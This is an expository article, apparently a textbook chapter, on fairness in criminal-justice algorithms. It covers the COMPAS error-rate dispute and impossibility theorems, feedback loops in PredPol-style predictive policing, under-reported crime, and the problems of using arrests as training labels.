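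A designer can choose which of the three rates to leave unequal. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate of 23%, while keeping PPV at 59% in both groups, would mean missing about 68% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested, compared with 28% in the actual data. If Black defendants instead had the same two error rates as white defendants, a flagged Black defendant would have a 70% chance of rearrest and a flagged white defendant a 59% chance. Chouldechova thinks this last compromise may be the best one in some cases, and shows that allowing even a small difference in PPV makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

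### The same conflict for scores

A flag throws away most of the information in a ten-point score, so one might suspect that the cut-off causes the trouble. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict remains without one. Their scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, and they consider three conditions:

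- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.6, 60% have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

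The proof is short. Suppose a group has N people, of whom pN have the outcome. Calibration means that the scores in the group add up to pN, because at each score level the total score equals the number of people with the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

(1 − p)N x + pN y = pN, so x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the right-hand side differs too, unless y = 1. If y is 0.6, for example, x has to be 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. If y = 1, then x = 0, so everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

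When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but such a score can't distinguish between people. A more informative score may still fail to meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies however the score is produced, so it covers a judge's own estimates as well as software, and scores that take race into account as well as those that don't.

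These results do not show that COMPAS's scores were fair, or even good, though they are sometimes read as a defence of it. In ProPublica's data, the risk category put a random pair of defendants in the right order about 64% of the time. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used a standard statistical model to predict violent rearrest slightly better than the company's score did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. A better score could have reduced the errors in both groups. The results also do not show that equal error rates are unattainable. Some methods enforce them, but a score then no longer means the same thing in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how to settle this conflict, so choosing between the criteria takes a further argument.

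### The case for one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that detaining a defendant who would otherwise commit a violent crime prevents one crime, and that every detention does as much harm as c violent crimes. Detaining a person with risk r then has an expected net benefit of r − c, so the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above c and release everyone else, whatever their race. The researchers prove that if false positive rates must also be equal across groups, the best policy generally has a different cut-off for each group.

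Error rates differ between groups under a single cut-off because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose everyone has a known risk of either 20% or 60%, and a court detains people whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| People who would not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
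| Of these, detained | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, and 60% of the people it detains in each group would have reoffended, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group A. To lower group A's rate to 11%, the court would have to release 333 of the 500 high-risk people in group A while detaining all high-risk people in group B. To raise group B's rate to 33%, it would have to detain 200 people in group B with a 20% risk while releasing everyone in group A with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The fairness of a cut-off concerns people just above and just below it, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side, including people far from it.

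Error rates can differ even when base rates don't. If everyone in a third group had a risk of exactly 40%, that group would have the same base rate as group A, but the court would detain nobody in it and its false positive rate would be zero.

To see how equalizing error rates would affect violent crime, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the risk of a violent rearrest for 3,377 Broward defendants and compared policies that each detain 30% of them. A single risk cut-off would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. Under the best policy with equal false positive rates, 14% of the people detained would be lower-risk defendants whom the single cut-off would release. An equal number of higher-risk defendants would be released instead, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7%. Detaining equal shares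 of both groups would raise it by an estimated 9%. These estimates come from one county and leave out long-term effects, such as what heavier detention does to a neighbourhood over many years.

The argument also applies when a flag brings help. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used US survey data to estimate who should be tested for diabetes. Earlier evidence suggested that patients typically benefit from a test if their risk is above 1.5%. Using that cut-off for everyone would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both miss rates to 0.7%. But white patients with a 1% risk would then have a test expected to do them more harm than good, and Asian patients with a 2% risk would go without one likely to benefit them. Members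 of both groups would be worse off, and because screening capacity is not scarce here, withholding a test from one patient would not free up a place for another.

This is a strong case against equal error rates as a goal in themselves, but it depends on good estimates of risk, and calibration alone is weak evidence of those. Suppose the third group above was really a mixture of people at 20% and 60% risk, like group A, and the designer had ignored every feature that could tell them apart. Giving everyone in it a score of 40% would still be calibrated, and the 50% cut-off would still release them all while detaining half of group A. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with a similar example and compare it to redlining, in which US lenders judged applicants by neighbourhood and so turned away creditworthy members of minorities. They found no evidence that anyone had built a risk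 score this way on purpose, but choosing features carelessly can have the same effect.

COMPAS also failed the calibration test for sex. Among defendants rated high risk, ProPublica estimated that 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended within two years, so a cut-off that ignored sex held women to a stricter standard. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. Under the argument from risk, the remedy is to include sex in the risk estimate and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin includes sex in its estimates.

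### The case for weighing error rates anyway

A single cut-off may be the best use of a risk score and still place an unequal burden on people who would never have reoffended. Chouldechova calculated this burden for a simple rule that gives flagged people a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short penalties. With the Broward error rates and penalties 12 months apart, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. Among people with a new arrest, the difference would be about 2.4 months. When she applied similar rules to the Broward data using Pennsylvania's sentence ranges, Black defendants had longer average sentences, with or without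 a new arrest, except for the most serious charges, where the samples were small.

These sentences are hypothetical, and a defender of the single cut-off can reply that no court knows in advance who will reoffend, and that a Black and a white defendant with the same risk would get the same sentence. But the calculation shows that the harm from errors depends on the penalty as well as the score. If a flag led to help with housing or drug treatment instead of detention, the same error rates would leave more white defendants without help they needed.

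In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) gives a different reason to take error rates seriously. She argues that equal meaning concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In Broward County there were about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. She thinks a difference in this ratio is not itself unfair, but gives reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the score compounds an earlier injustice.

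Error rates will often differ between groups even when nothing is wrong with the score. In the example with known risks, every risk estimate is exactly right, yet group A has 200 false positives and 100 false negatives, while group B has 80 and 160. A difference in error rates is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as a quantity to remove. An investigator can ask whether the score omits useful features, whether a feature means the same thing in both groups, and where the higher recorded risk comes from.

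The two camps prefer different criteria, but their remedies overlap. Hellman thinks the most promising remedy is greater accuracy, even if that means using race to decide which other features should count. Housing instability, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. She argues that US law allows this use of race more often than designers assume. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also recommend better data, and add that a court could detain fewer people overall or replace detention with community supervision, so that each false positive does less harm. None of these changes requires different cut-offs for different races, which would probably face the strictest form of review in US courts.

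Both proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about how the labels came about, and in their courtroom example the outcome is rearrest. Chouldechova acknowledges that the outcome of interest is reoffending, which the Broward data do not record. Her equation holds for both rearrest and reoffending, but the numbers that go into it may differ. If police catch white offenders less often than Black offenders, equal rearrest rates at a score of 7 would mean that white defendants with that score reoffend more often, and the score would understate their risk relative to that of Black defendants.

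## Drug crime in Oakland: police records as training data

The Broward data record arrests, so they don't show who offended without getting caught. Drug use is easier to check because a US national health survey asks people directly what they have taken. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used that survey to test police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and then examined what a predictive policing program would learn from those records.

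Predictive policing programs use past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, or in some cases who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. PredPol, one of the largest US vendors, forecast locations. It was one of the few vendors to publish its algorithm, so Lum and Isaac could run it themselves.

### Two maps of one city

PredPol's algorithm divides a city into small squares. Each day it forecasts the rate of crime in each square from the crimes already on record there:

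λ = μ + Σ θω e<sup>−ωs</sup>

Here λ is the forecast, μ is the square's background rate, the sum runs over the square's past records, and s is the number of days since each record. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a new record raises the forecast by 0.02 crimes a day at first, and the effect halves about every week. Seismologists developed this type of model to forecast aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites a critic who explains that the model suits earthquakes better than crime because there are seismographs everywhere, so every earthquake leaves a record.

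To estimate how much drug crime leaves no record, Lum and Isaac used a synthetic population, an artificial list of Oakland residents whose characteristics match the census. They used the survey to estimate how many of these residents used illicit drugs, and mapped the result. The estimated drug users were spread across the city, with more where more people lived. The police records from 2010, however, clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

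Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records to forecast drug crime for every day of 2011. The algorithm flagged squares that the records already over-represented. Patrols following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although the survey suggested that all these groups used drugs about equally. The patrols would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately. The algorithm uses no data on race. In Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum said there was nothing wrong with the algorithm, since it had learned the patterns in its data.

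The survey-based map is also an estimate. A national survey can't show whether people in West Oakland use more drugs than similar people elsewhere, and some respondents hide their drug use. Lum and Isaac answer that people have much more reason to hide it from the police than from health researchers. A real difference in drug use is also unlikely to explain such a large gap. If 5% of people in the rest of the city used drugs, the rate in the two clusters could be at most 20 times as high, even if everyone there used drugs.

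### Objections to the study

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum addressed the objection that the map placed drug users where they lived, although people do not always take drugs at home. She replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs. She added that dealing is less likely to happen near a person's home, but that about 65% of the police records concerned possession rather than dealing.

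This only partly answers the objection. Police seldom see what happens indoors, so the possession records may reflect where people carry and use drugs in public. But if that explains the clusters, the records do not show where drug use happens, and a program trained on them would still concentrate police on the people who are easiest to catch.

Another objection was that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that her data were also crime reports and included incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

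PredPol also said that it did not predict drug crime. Lum said that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with the survey, and that their argument applied to any unrepresentative crime data. She added that a US government forecasting competition was asking entrants to predict drug crime. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company predicted drug crime, among other offences. The company later said that it advised clients against predicting drug crime. But PredPol's software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences for police in Piscataway, New Jersey, according to The Markup, a news organisation that obtained the forecasts.

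The objection still limits how far the Oakland result extends. Police find many drug offences by looking for them, but they learn of most burglaries from victims' calls. This difference matters even more once patrols start adding offences to the records.

### How patrols add to the records

The comparison of targeting rates assumes that patrols do not change how many crimes the police record. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes in every square that the algorithm targeted, and used the extra records in later forecasts. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the squares it had already targeted. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in Oakland.

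A smaller example makes the feedback loop easier to follow. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but the police have 60 past records from the first and 50 from the second.

1. The program ranks the first area higher because it has more records.
2. The police send the day's patrol there.
3. The patrol finds and records 10 offences. It would have found 10 in the second area as well, but nobody was there to look.
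4. The program updates its forecast with 70 and 50 records, and the first area comes out on top again.

| | Records, first area | Records, second area | First area's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| After 1 day | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| After 5 days | 110 | 50 | 69% |
| After 10 days | 160 | 50 | 76% |

The true share is 50% throughout, so the police's estimate has become less accurate even though they have more data. If residents of each area also reported 10 crimes a day, the police would have records of 260 crimes in the first area and 150 in the second after ten days, and the first area's share would eventually level off at two thirds.

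Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a less extreme rule, under which each area's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records. They modelled the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

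When both areas have equal crime, the share of red balls in the urn settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. Starting from 60 and 50, the first area's share would average 55% and usually end up between 45% and 64%. Starting from one ball of each colour, every split would be equally likely. Continued patrols do not tend to move the share towards the correct 50%.

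If crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime tends to 100% in the long run. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to one area and an 11% chance in the other. The second area should get 52% of the patrols, but it eventually gets nearly all of them. In the urn model, an area's share of the balls sets its chance of being patrolled, and each crime found there adds a ball. An area therefore gains balls in proportion to both its crime rate and the balls it already has, so a small advantage compounds. With rates this close, the shift is extremely slow. Starting from 50 balls each, the second area would need about 100,000 before it had twice as many as the first.

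Discarding older records speeds this up, and PredPol trained only on recent ones. Ensign and colleagues therefore gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed each day and set up the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most police records (609) to the area with the second most (379). Estimated drug use justified sending 57% of patrols to the first area, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

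Residents' reports greatly weaken the loop in this model because they come from both areas wherever the officer is. If reports match true crime rates and count as much as what officers find, the model's equations give the area with the 11% rate about 54% of the patrols, close to the correct 52%. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains. When they simulated PredPol's algorithm with both residents' reports and officers' findings, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

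Their correction discards a share of the crimes found in each area equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose two areas have equal crime and 90% of patrols go to the first, so that officers find 90 offences there and 10 in the second. Dropping 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's leaves 9 in each. A reweighting version keeps every record but divides each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 100 in each. With the correction, the simulated urns approached the true shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated noisily around the correct values.

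Police could filter their records this way without changing the vendor's software, but they would need to know which records came from patrols and how often officers visited each area. They would also have to patrol everywhere occasionally, at random if necessary, because weighting cannot correct for an area that officers never visit. The method also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in one area, the corrected records will still exaggerate its crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work without this assumption.

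### Trials and actual forecasts

For crime in general, police discover only a small part of what is recorded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures in which victims or witnesses account for around 80% of reported crimes, and police at the scene for about 6%. A Pittsburgh field experiment, reported in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), focused on serious offences whose reporting depends less on police presence. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova note in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021) that officers there made only 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols of forecast areas. So few arrests can't add much to the records.

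*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) looked for racial bias in a randomised trial of the same algorithm in Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day's map came at random from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

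The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but more crime also occurred in those boxes. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

These results are reassuring only about whether the algorithm made the racial pattern of arrests worse than analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues say that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that they lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The trial was also a weak test for feedback, because algorithm and analyst alternated within the same divisions and records from one day's patrols could influence later maps made by either. The researchers,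 whom Akpinar and colleagues describe as affiliated with PredPol, add that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts rely on arrests or on offences that police can choose whether to pursue. Drug possession is such an offence, so their findings do not contradict Lum and Isaac's.

In 2021 The Markup published an analysis of PredPol's actual forecasts, which a reporter had found on an unprotected server. It covered 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties. In at least 32 of them, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the whole jurisdiction. White residents were over-represented in the least-targeted neighbourhoods in at least 28, and low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted ones in at least 27.

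The company replied that its software had no demographic data and that the predictions fell where residents reported more crime. The Markup could not rule this out, because it had no independent measure of crime. It also could not tell how often police had followed the predictions, because almost every department refused to release those data. The analysis therefore shows that the predictions fell unevenly, but not how much of the unevenness reflected real crime.

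In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders found that the company's algorithm would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team devised a version that reduced the disparity but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would have reduced protection for neighbourhoods where people were most often victims of crime. This is a serious argument if the records correctly show where those neighbourhoods are.

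### Victims who do not call the police

Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when victims in some areas report crimes less often than in others. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had experienced a crime that year and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's districts. They simulated six years of crime based on the survey, removed the unreported crimes, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked 50 kilometre-wide squares as hot spots.

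| District | Share of residents who were victims | Share of victims who reported | Predicted hot spots, relative to the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city and the lowest reporting rate, so it lost most of the patrols it should have had. No simulated patrols added records, so feedback did not contribute to the errors. The PredPol-style model put about the right number of hot spots in each district when it was trained on all crimes, reported or not. A simple moving average trained on reported crimes made much the same errors as the PredPol-style model trained on the same data.

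One possible correction is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but did not reliably identify the right squares. At a reporting rate of 13%, each report stands for nearly eight crimes, so a single report can decide whether a square becomes a hot spot. Police also rarely have such detailed reporting rates.

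It isn't clear which US neighbourhoods would lose patrols. Isaac cites a study in which non-white victims were less likely to report crimes, but The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites government figures in which Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report them.

Police behaviour also affects how often residents report crime, so their reports are partly inside the feedback loop. Isaac describes a study of 26 US cities in which having 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% higher reporting rate for household thefts. Mistrust of police can reduce reporting. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls.

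### Predictive policing after PredPol

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and The Markup reported in 2023 that the company would shut down at the end of that year. Some clients had lost interest, partly because of the software's poor accuracy. The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the relevant shift. Of the 13 agencies that had answered questions for the 2021 analysis, 11 no longer used the software.

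Another company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers. It said it had not bought the crime prediction code, but it had already acquired HunchLab, a forecasting company that competed with Geolitica, in 2018. SoundThinking (2026) still listed ResourceRouter, the patrol product it had planned to integrate Geolitica's technology into.

Police can create the same feedback without prediction software if they choose where to patrol from pins on a map. Lum told Science News that she would still prefer the pins, because everyone can see what they represent, while an algorithm lends undue legitimacy to the choice of target. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot spots policing, which sends officers where recorded crime has been densest.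 The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore, whose police began using predictive models around 2018.

With PredPol's algorithm, police detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the simulation's eight scenarios. In five, the algorithm also gave Black and white neighbourhoods the most equal average shares of police. But its disparities grew faster on most measures, so the ranking might change over a longer period. Police attention shifted towards Black neighbourhoods with data on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios with data on all crimes. The simulation treated Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes and assumed the same reporting rate everywhere, so it could not reveal distortions already in the records.

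Some researchers now examine the records before anyone uses them to make forecasts. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime patterns and checks whether each area's reporting profile is consistent with the rest of its group. An unusual profile could mean that victims there have stopped calling the police, or that the area really is different. The paper does not estimate how much crime is missing.

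## Rearrest scores in a US county: when the label is an arrest

Courts want scores such as COMPAS, whose error rates started the dispute in Broward County, to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train the scores on whether police arrest the person again. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that validation studies also tend to measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, so these studies share any distortion in the training data.

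### How well arrests track offending

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is biased because social biases distort the relationship between offending and arrest. The size and direction of the distortion depend on the crime. The Oakland pattern appears nationwide for drug crimes. Black Americans are more than twice as likely as white Americans to be arrested for them, although surveys suggest that they commit them no more often. Police have less discretion over arrests for violent crime, and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in a national survey. Some criminologists therefore treat arrests for violence as an almost racially unbiased measure of offending.

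Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that a match on average can still hide large differences between places and offences. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
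|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

These gaps are the reverse of the one for drugs, and geography explains much of them. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's recorded simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

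Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Agencies may also record incidents differently. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A score trained on rearrests will reflect this difference in arrest rates, whatever its cause. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault next year. At these arrest rates, the chance of rearrest is about 10% for the person in Memphis and about 22% for the person in Nashville. Arrest rates also vary by type of offence. Rape seldom leads to an arrest, so a score will tend to underestimate the risk from people likely to commit it.

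The study covers only offences known to the police, and victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. The chance of arrest per offence is therefore lower than in the table, and differences in reporting could widen or narrow the gaps.

A label other than arrest might work better. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model trained on convictions, so that nearly everyone labelled as reoffending had done so. But convictions miss more offences than arrests do, and since they usually start with an arrest, they also reflect differences in whom police catch. *Man and machine* describes outcomes such as missed court dates as more reliable. These depend less on police resources, but a person who misses a hearing has not necessarily harmed anyone.

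### How many hidden offences would change the verdict

Even if nobody can count the missing offences, it is possible to calculate how many would overturn a conclusion about a score. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists". To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended, and that all hidden recidivists are white. The second assumption represents the view that white offenders escape arrest more often, but the method does not require it.

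If another 12% of white defendants in Broward County, about 294 of the 2,454 in ProPublica's data, had reoffended without being rearrested, white and Black defendants would have reoffended at the same rate. The true error rates would then depend on how many of those 294 people COMPAS had flagged.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share reoffending among people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
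| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White defendants, if COMPAS flagged none of the 294 | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White defendants, if it flagged half | 17% | 48% | 76% |
| White defendants, if it flagged all | 5% | 37% | 94% |

Here the base rates are equal, yet neither gap in error rates can close, because COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. The gaps therefore don't merely reflect unequal base rates, as people sometimes take the impossibility results to show. At most one gap can narrow, since the gap in false positive rates would narrow only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists, and the gap in false negative rates only if it had flagged more than 52%.

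Calibration, the main defence of COMPAS, is also fragile. The score passes a standard statistical test of calibration by race, but it would fail if there were 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8. If hidden recidivists were limited to a tenth of the recorded ones at each score, 30 would be enough to make it fail.

Offences that don't lead to arrest can also make a sound score look biased. Fogliato and colleagues used Pennsylvania sentencing data to build a score that appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated for actual reoffending. Lowering white offenders' scores would then have introduced a bias.

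These are extreme cases, and the researchers expect real hidden recidivists to be spread across the range of scores. The later data on assault and robbery suggest that Black offenders may escape arrest more often for those crimes. If so, the analysis should assign more of the hidden cases to that group.

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to other fairness criteria and other data faults, and applied it to 14 standard datasets. They report that even minor faults could make many assessments uninformative. Demographic parity, which needs no outcome labels, was the most robust criterion, and predictive parity was the most fragile.

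### When an extra feature makes a score worse

A developer who has to use arrests as the label can still choose the features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that including every available feature can be the wrong choice when the label is a proxy. Including them all is the usual advice, on the theory that useful information improves predictions and training will give the rest little weight.

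Suppose two areas each have 1,000 people who commit two offences a year and 1,000 who commit four. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first area and a quarter in the second. Now take everyone who had exactly one arrest last year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People with one arrest who commit two offences a year | 500 | 375 |
| People with one arrest who commit four offences a year | 250 | 422 |
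| Average offences next year | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Average arrests next year | 1.3 | 0.8 |

All these people have the same record, but those in the heavily policed area acquired it with fewer offences on average, because police there catch a larger share of offences. They will probably offend less in future too, yet they will be arrested more often. A score trained on rearrests would rank them as higher risk if it used area as an input. Without area, it would give everyone the same score, which is still wrong but closer to the truth.

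Zanger-Tishler and colleagues put this structure into a simulated model. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are past and future criminal behaviour, and A₀ and A₁ are past and future arrests:

B₀ = βZ + noise, B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise, A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

The direct effect of policing on arrests is α, and the effect of behaviour on arrests is γ. The link between neighbourhood and behaviour is β. The noise terms in past and future behaviour have covariance δ, so people who offended unusually often before tend to do so again. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β. Their simple model predicts future arrests from past arrests, and their complex model also uses the neighbourhood.

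The complex model, which includes neighbourhood, always predicts arrests better, but the simple model predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38. If neighbourhood has no link to behaviour, the equations give a root mean squared error (a measure of the typical size of a mistake) of 0.99 for the simple model and 1.07 for the complex one when predicting behaviour. Predicting the average for everyone would give 1.00, a smaller error than the complex model's.

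### The theorem

The general result needs no particular model of crime. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the features a developer will certainly use, and Z the features in question. Let C be the best prediction of the proxy from X and Z, and S the best prediction of it from X alone. The theorem compares their average squared errors on the true outcome:

E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 E[Cov(C, Y | X)]

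E stands for an average, Var for variance and Cov for covariance. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The bar means "among people with the same". The first two terms on the right measure how much Z helps predict the proxy, and their difference is never negative. If, among people with the same X, the complex prediction tends to fall as the true outcome rises, the last term adds to the total and the complex model has the larger error.

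The corollary covers a single feature Z that enters the complex prediction linearly, as c × Z. Dropping Z reduces the error on the true outcome if

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs,

or if the first of them is zero while Z still changes the prediction. In words, a developer should drop a feature when, given the other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

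In the simulated model, the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests, among people with equal past arrests, is never negative. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour is −αγδ when β is zero. With their settings, the two covariances have opposite signs, at 0.31 for future arrests and −0.064 for future behaviour.

Opposite signs are sufficient, but not necessary, for dropping a feature to help. In the linear case, if a feature's covariance with the proxy is positive, the theorem implies that dropping the feature helps whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half that value. This is why the simple model still performs better at values of β where both covariances are positive. Unlike the rule about signs, this rule requires both outcomes to be on the same scale. If the proxy differs from the truth only by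 random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice that more information helps is correct.

### The county's felony cases

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 real cases of people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models on actual rearrests. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

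The county has no record of who really reoffended, so they simulated it. Each person's chance of a future offence was

1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), with s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. The number ρ sets how location relates to offending among people with the same age and record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests outside such an area, the chance is 43%. Inside one, it is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

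They varied ρ from −2 to 2 and used the AUC to measure how well each model ranked people by simulated offending. The simple model did better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. They also found that a smaller set of features did better in hospital data that include a measure of the true outcome.

The county data therefore do not show whether to leave location out. A developer can compute the correlation between location and rearrest from the records, but not the correlation between location and offending, because the records do not measure offending. The developer has to assume the sign of that correlation or infer it from outside evidence.

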